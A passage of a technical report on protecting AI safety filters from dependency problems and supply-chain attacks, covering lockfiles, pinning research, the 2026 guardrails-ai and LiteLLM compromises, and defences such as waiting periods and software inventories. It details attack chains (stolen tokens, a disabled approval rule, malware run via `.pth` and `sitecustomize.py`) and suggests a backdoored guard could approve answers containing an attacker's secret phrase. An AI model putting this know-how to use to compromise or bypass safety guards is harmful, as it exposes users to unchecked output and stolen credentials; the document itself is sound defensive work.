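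A safety library's developers can test against locked versions for months while new users install a broken combination, as may have happened with ModelScan and NumPy. Gamage and colleagues recommend that library developers still commit a lockfile and run their tests both with and without it. The unlocked run shows what a new user would get that day.

### Pinning only the direct dependencies

In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) measured what happens when a project pins its direct dependencies to fixed versions and leaves the rest free. They studied npm, the main package system for JavaScript, using 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects. For each, they worked out which packages npm would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, first with the original version ranges and then with every direct dependency pinned.

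| Average per project | Original ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency links that accept new versions | 432 | 428 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning barely reduced the number of places where a malicious update could enter, because most of them were further down the dependency tree. In a statistical model, pinning increased that number for projects with 498 or more dependencies. npm can install several versions of the same package side by side, and pinning made these duplicates, each with its own dependencies, more common.

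That reversal should not occur in Python, where an environment normally holds one version of each package. He and colleagues expect pinning elsewhere to help slightly but cause more dependency conflicts. The more basic result, which is the `tokenkit` problem on a larger scale, probably still applies, since Python packages also tend to declare version ranges.

The vulnerability figures are a poor estimate of how many vulnerabilities a lockfile would let accumulate. The simulation pinned each package to the lowest version its range allowed, which was often older than the version a lockfile would have recorded that day. It also assumed that nobody updated a pin for a year. But a lockfile freezes transitive dependencies too, so a neglected one could accumulate more vulnerabilities than these pins did.

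He et al. advise application developers to lock the whole dependency tree and commit the lockfile, as 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample had done. They also simulated a change to npm that would let libraries pass their locks on to users. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages used this feature and reviewed every update, the average spread of an attack would fall by 76%, compared with 30% under npm's current rules. This would be hard to copy in Python, because two libraries that required different locked versions of NumPy could not share an environment.

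### Keeping the lock from going stale

*PyPitfall* gives some idea of how often a Python team can get a security fix just by updating its lockfile. The study worked out the dependencies of 378,573 of the 616,266 PyPI packages it tried, using their latest versions, and checked them against 67 hand-picked vulnerabilities in Python libraries. Of these packages, 4,655 (1.2%) had requirements that allowed only vulnerable versions of some dependency. Another 141,044 (37%) allowed both vulnerable and safe versions.

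The larger number does not mean that 37% of packages install something vulnerable, because in a fresh environment pip normally picks the newest permitted version, which is usually patched. The tool also compared requirements one at a time, so another package in the same dependency tree may have ruled out the vulnerable version. A single library, `urllib3`, was involved in 71% of these cases. But the list of 67 vulnerabilities covers only a small part of those on record, so a fuller list would add cases.

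If a package's requirements allow a safe version of a dependency, an old lockfile may still pin the vulnerable one, but updating the lockfile is enough to fix this. If they allow only vulnerable versions, updating the lockfile won't help until the package's developers widen the range. When that package is a safety filter, the team can accept the vulnerability, run without the filter, or move the filter to its own environment to limit the damage. *PyPitfall* did not report on safety libraries separately.

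A lock delays fixes less than it may seem, because even an unlocked service gets them only when its team rebuilds the container. If the team rebuilds every six months, the service waits about three months for a fix on average, and then gets it together with every other change since the last build. A locked service waits three or four days on average if it has a tested update every week, or about two weeks if it has one every month.

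For each scheduled update, the team can run `uv lock --upgrade` on a separate branch, build a fresh image, and run `check_filter` and a set of labelled examples in it. If the results are good, the team adopts the new lockfile and keeps the old one in the project's history in case it needs to revert. One developer in the interviews repaired a broken update by copying an entry from an earlier lockfile.

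Urgent fixes shouldn't wait for the schedule. `uv lock --upgrade-package tokenkit` updates one package and generally leaves the others alone, so there is less to test. Services such as Dependabot can read the lockfile and warn the team about a flaw in `tokenkit`, even though the chat service's own requirements may never mention that package. A team that waits a few days before accepting new releases, as a precaution against malicious ones, needs an exception for urgent fixes.

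Almost all the developers Gamage and colleagues interviewed used bots that propose updates, and some worried about the delay before the changes went in. Letting the bot merge an update whenever the tests pass removes most of that delay, but then only the tests can catch an update that breaks the filter. If no test runs a harmful answer through `screen`, the bot could merge `tokenkit` 2.5.0, and the new lock would keep the filter broken.

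## When the safety package itself is compromised

A lockfile's hashes do not help if the locked file was malicious from the start. In 2026, attackers published credential-stealing versions of two Python packages that can serve as safety components, LiteLLM and the output validator guardrails-ai. In their accounts of the attacks, the maintainers did not mention any change to what the guards blocked. However, malicious code inside a guard could, for example, make it approve every answer containing a phrase that only the attacker knows, and the guard would still pass a known-positive test.

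### guardrails-ai 0.10.1 and the quarantine

*Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (GitHub, 2026), an advisory from the project's maintainers, reports that an attacker published that version on PyPI at about 01:00 UTC on 12 May. According to the security company Gurucul's summary of the maintainers' longer account, the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start automated workflows in several of the project's code repositories.

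OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) identifies the code as part of a worm that steals credentials and uses them to infect other packages. The maintainers saw no requests to their own servers from version 0.10.1, but this is weak reassurance because OSV lists four outside domains linked to the malware, and the stolen data presumably went there.

Security researchers identified the release within about two hours, and PyPI then quarantined the project. A quarantine hides every release of a project from installers while PyPI's administrators investigate, which makes sense when nobody knows what else the attacker controls. Because the quarantine also blocked the clean releases, the maintainers told users to install version 0.10.0 from GitHub until it ended.

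If a team missed this instruction, pip would have failed to find guardrails-ai. If the team's build script ignored install errors, the build would have finished without the guard, and a service that imported the guard inside a `try` block would have started as usual. This is an inference from how pip and such scripts work, and the advisory reports no such case. Services already running and new copies of an existing container image kept their guard. Fresh builds and machines that install packages at launch were at risk.

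The GitHub workaround also weakened other protections. pip cannot check a hash for a code repository, so adding the GitHub address to a hashed requirements file causes an error unless the team relaxes hash checking. The suggested command named the tag `v0.10.0`, and anyone with enough access to a repository can usually move a tag to different code. The maintainers had confirmed that the tag was clean, but naming the exact commit would have been safer. A team with its own copy of the 0.10.0 wheel could install from that instead of using PyPI or GitHub.

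Two days after the attack, the maintainers were due to cancel every API key for Guardrails Hub, their collection of ready-made checks. They warned users to replace their keys first to avoid an interruption. A build that still used an old key to download checks from the Hub could also have silently lost those checks.

### LiteLLM 1.107.0 and its own release pipeline

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language-model services. Companies can run it as a gateway, a server that all their model requests pass through, and apply guardrails there. According to its release notes, LiteLLM *v1.83.3-stable* adds an `on_error` setting that can let requests continue when a guardrail fails.

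LiteLLM acknowledges that on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company quickly removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but nobody did.

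On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter that system and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used this token to obtain the tokens of two engineers and tried to make the release repository build from a different, malicious repository. The attacker could not get the approval needed for this change, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction.

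A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used a different stolen token for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

According to Park (2026) in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the incident reports, the package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and malicious container images stayed on Docker Hub until 14:20. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but Park notes that this includes mirrors and automated caches, so the number of infected machines is unknown.

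*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the release added three files to Python's package directory. Whenever Python starts, it runs `sitecustomize.py` and the import lines in any `.pth` file in that directory. The malware used both, so it ran even in programs that never imported LiteLLM. Because pip is also a Python program, running it would trigger the malware, so LiteLLM advises deleting the malicious files before reinstalling the package with pip.

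The malware also read the environment variables of every process it had permission to inspect. These variables often contain access keys. Running a filter in its own virtual environment avoids version conflicts but gives little protection against theft if the filter shares a container with the chat service. A separate container that holds only the filter's own credentials gives much better protection.

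An operator who chose guardrails-ai may also have LiteLLM without having chosen it. Releases of guardrails-ai from 2024 appear to have required LiteLLM and to have accepted any version from 1.37.14 up to but not including 2.0, a range that would admit 1.107.0. Later releases may have dropped or narrowed the requirement. Neither the maintainers' advisory nor the entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, mentions LiteLLM. An operator can check a particular service by searching its lockfile, which does not start Python:

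```
grep -n litellm uv.lock
```

If the name appears, an unlocked build on the morning of 21 October could have installed the LiteLLM malware along with a clean copy of guardrails-ai.

In March, attackers had already published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which StepSecurity identifies as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that in November attackers did the same to Microsoft's agent-framework, a library for building AI agents, and that the malicious code again ran every time Python started.

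### The right publisher and the wrong source

Projects have traditionally uploaded packages to PyPI with an API token, a kind of password that works from anywhere until someone revokes it. A stolen token made the March attack on LiteLLM possible.

Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived upload token. A project registers a workflow, such as a release script that runs on GitHub, with PyPI. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed proof of identity. PyPI compares the proof with the registration and, if they match, issues an upload token that expires within minutes.

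LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, presented it together with a separate release repository and signed container images. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide that discusses the attack, says that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely", which is roughly true of stolen PyPI tokens. The October attacker did not need a token and instead changed what the registered workflow built. PyPI accepted the upload because it came from the right workflow.

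An attestation is a signed statement that links a file's hash to the workflow that published it. PEP 740, a Python standard from 2024, lets PyPI store attestations alongside packages but does not require installers to check them. A user who checks them can detect a file that someone uploaded from another computer with a stolen token.

This would not have exposed LiteLLM 1.107.0, because a genuine attestation would have named LiteLLM's real release workflow. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes the same problem on npm, the JavaScript package index, where a malicious release came with valid provenance, npm's equivalent of an attestation.

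Comparing the package with its public source code would have worked better. Singh did this and found an added line in the build configuration that appears in no public commit. However, such comparisons are hard to automate when a project's releases are untidy. The source code tagged 1.107.0 listed its version as 1.108.0. The release matched a later commit except for five edited files. Four of those edits also appear in legitimate LiteLLM releases, so a tool that rejected any package with differences would have rejected those releases too.

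A narrower rule could flag any release that adds a `.pth` file or a `sitecustomize.py`, since few packages need either. It would have caught 1.107.0 and one of the two March versions, but missed the other, which carried the same malware in its ordinary code.

In November, LiteLLM replaced the stored key it used to sign releases with "keyless" signatures, which depend on the workflow's identity. An attacker can no longer steal the key and sign files elsewhere. But this would not have helped in October, when the real pipeline produced the signature.

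### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, or "dependency cooldown", makes the installer ignore releases younger than a chosen age. uv has a setting for this:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "3 days"
```

Researchers found the malicious guardrails-ai release within about two hours, and LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes. Waiting even one day before installing new releases would very probably have kept out both.

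Security companies scan new packages as they appear, so the benefit of waiting to install a release only partly depends on other people installing it first and getting infected. Outside researchers found the guardrails-ai malware, and Park credits researchers at the security company Upwind with the first report about LiteLLM 1.107.0.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* attributes the discovery of the March attack to a bug, without which the attack "could have gone undetected for days or weeks". In 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux, was public for about five weeks before anyone noticed, so a three-day wait would not have stopped an attack like that.

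A package installer's waiting period does not cover container images. LiteLLM's `latest` image tag pointed to the malicious version for about two and a half hours, and anyone who pulled it then got the malware regardless of their uv settings. Pulling the image by its digest prevents this. Installing directly from GitHub, as guardrails-ai users had to do in May, also bypasses the waiting period.

The benefit depends on how often a team accepts new releases. An unlocked service that rebuilds every hour with no waiting period would have installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 at least once. A team that updates its lock once a week, at a random time, had about a 1% chance of installing it (103 of the week's 10,080 minutes). An update bot that merges new releases whenever the tests pass is closer to the hourly case. Running the tests would also have started Python, giving the malware access to the build system's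 keys before anyone saw a result.

### When the new release is an urgent fix

Waiting also delays security fixes. On 15 October, six days before the malicious release, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to install a LiteLLM patch immediately. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that AI makes it easier to turn a published fix into a working attack, so attacks can follow within hours. For a team that updates weekly, a three-day wait nearly doubles the average delay for a fix, to about 6.5 days.

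The delay is a good reason to allow exceptions, but not to give up waiting. Real Python recommends audits alongside waiting periods. An audit compares installed versions with public lists of known flaws, so it can tell a team which fix it needs. Somebody can then read the advisory and let in that release alone. For the security fix in `tokenkit` 2.4.3, published on 12 May, the settings would be:

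```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "3 days"
exclude-newer-package = { tokenkit = "2026-05-13" }
constraint-dependencies = ["tokenkit==2.4.3"]
```

The third line lets uv consider recent releases of `tokenkit`, and the fourth restricts uv to the repaired release. If an attacker publishes a malicious 2.4.4 the same afternoon, uv will not install it. The team can delete both lines once the fix is three days old.

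A team that handled the 15 October warning this way would have had the fix and still kept out version 1.107.0, whereas one that responded by permanently switching off its waiting period would have been exposed six days later. The person who approves an exception should also read about the flaw in a source other than the new release's notes, because an attacker who controls a release can describe it as an urgent fix.

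Exceptions to the waiting period could become routine for a package with many flaws. LiteLLM announced fixes for at least six other flaws in 2026. But three of them could be exploited only by someone who already had a valid gateway key, and another affected only installations that had turned on a setting that is off by default. A team can often confirm in a few minutes that it is not affected and let the waiting period run.

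Haste creates risks for publishers too, as when LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to release fixes faster. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) announces that the company will now distribute the most severe fixes privately before publishing them, so that organisations with access can upgrade before attackers have a patch to study. Everyone else will get the fix at the same time as the attackers, so those users most need a quick way to make exceptions.

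### Finding every affected copy

A software inventory, or software bill of materials (SBOM), lists the packages and versions in each image, including transitive dependencies. It does not keep malware out, but it helps companies answer a question Neely (2026) asks them in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, which is whether anyone could list which systems used the compromised package and which keys would need to change.

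A compromised package requires a quick response. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon Web Services credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

How soon an inventory check flags a compromised package depends on the list of known bad packages it uses. OSV's malicious-package record for guardrails-ai 0.10.1 dates from 05:49 UTC on 12 May, less than five hours after the release. GitHub published the maintainers' advisory on 19 May. The Python advisory database's entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), is dated 5 June, so a team that checked only that database would have learned of the problem more than three weeks after the release.

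Inventories of running services also miss some of the most exposed machines. A build job can install a malicious package, have its keys stolen and end within ten minutes, so a later scan would find nothing. A team therefore needs to keep a package list for every build, including builds it never deployed.

A team can also use the same lists to find missing guards. Comparing each image's list with the safety components the image should contain would identify any images built without guardrails-ai during the quarantine.

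### Which defences would have worked

The table applies six defences to each attack, for an operator who installs packages from PyPI.

| Defence | guardrails-ai 0.10.1 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | Unclear. It removes any stored PyPI token, but the attacker could start the project's own workflows | No. LiteLLM already used it, and the attacker redirected the trusted workflow |
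| Attestations | Only if the upload came from outside the usual workflow and the operator checked | No. The usual workflow published the file |
| Three-day waiting period | Yes. Researchers found the malware in about two hours | Yes. PyPI removed the release in under two hours |
| Hash-locked install | Yes, unless the team updated its lock while the release was available | Yes, with the same exception |
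| Software inventory | No, but it could identify affected systems within about five hours | No, but it shows where to replace keys |
| Start-up check | No. It does not look for theft, and importing the package may itself start the malware | No. The malware runs before the check does |

The lock keeps new releases out of ordinary rebuilds, and the waiting period protects the team when it updates the lock. LiteLLM's *Security Update* provided some evidence that the lock works when it reported in March that the project's official container image had escaped the compromise because it used pinned dependencies. The hashes that a package lists for its own files did not reveal the compromise. StepSecurity found that one of the malicious versions listed the malware file with a valid hash.

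The start-up check offers limited protection here. If LiteLLM were on the list of tested versions in `check_filter`, the check would report 1.107.0 as untested. By then Python has started and the malware has run, so any keys within reach may have been stolen. But if the check runs while the team is building the image, it can still stop that image from reaching users.

### Restoring the guard after an attack

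Recovering from a compromise can disable a guard that was still working. After either attack, an affected team had to replace every credential that the compromised machine could reach. Suppose a LiteLLM guardrail sends each answer to an outside moderation service. If the team cancels the old key for that service and forgets to give the guardrail the new one, every check fails. If `on_error` is set to let requests continue, the gateway then passes unchecked answers to users.

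A team might also bypass a compromised gateway and send requests straight to the model provider. The chatbot would then keep working without any guardrails that ran only in the gateway. No source reports either mistake in these incidents, but both are easy to make under pressure. A team would catch them by sending the known-positive test through the live service after the keys have changed, and again once traffic returns to the gateway.
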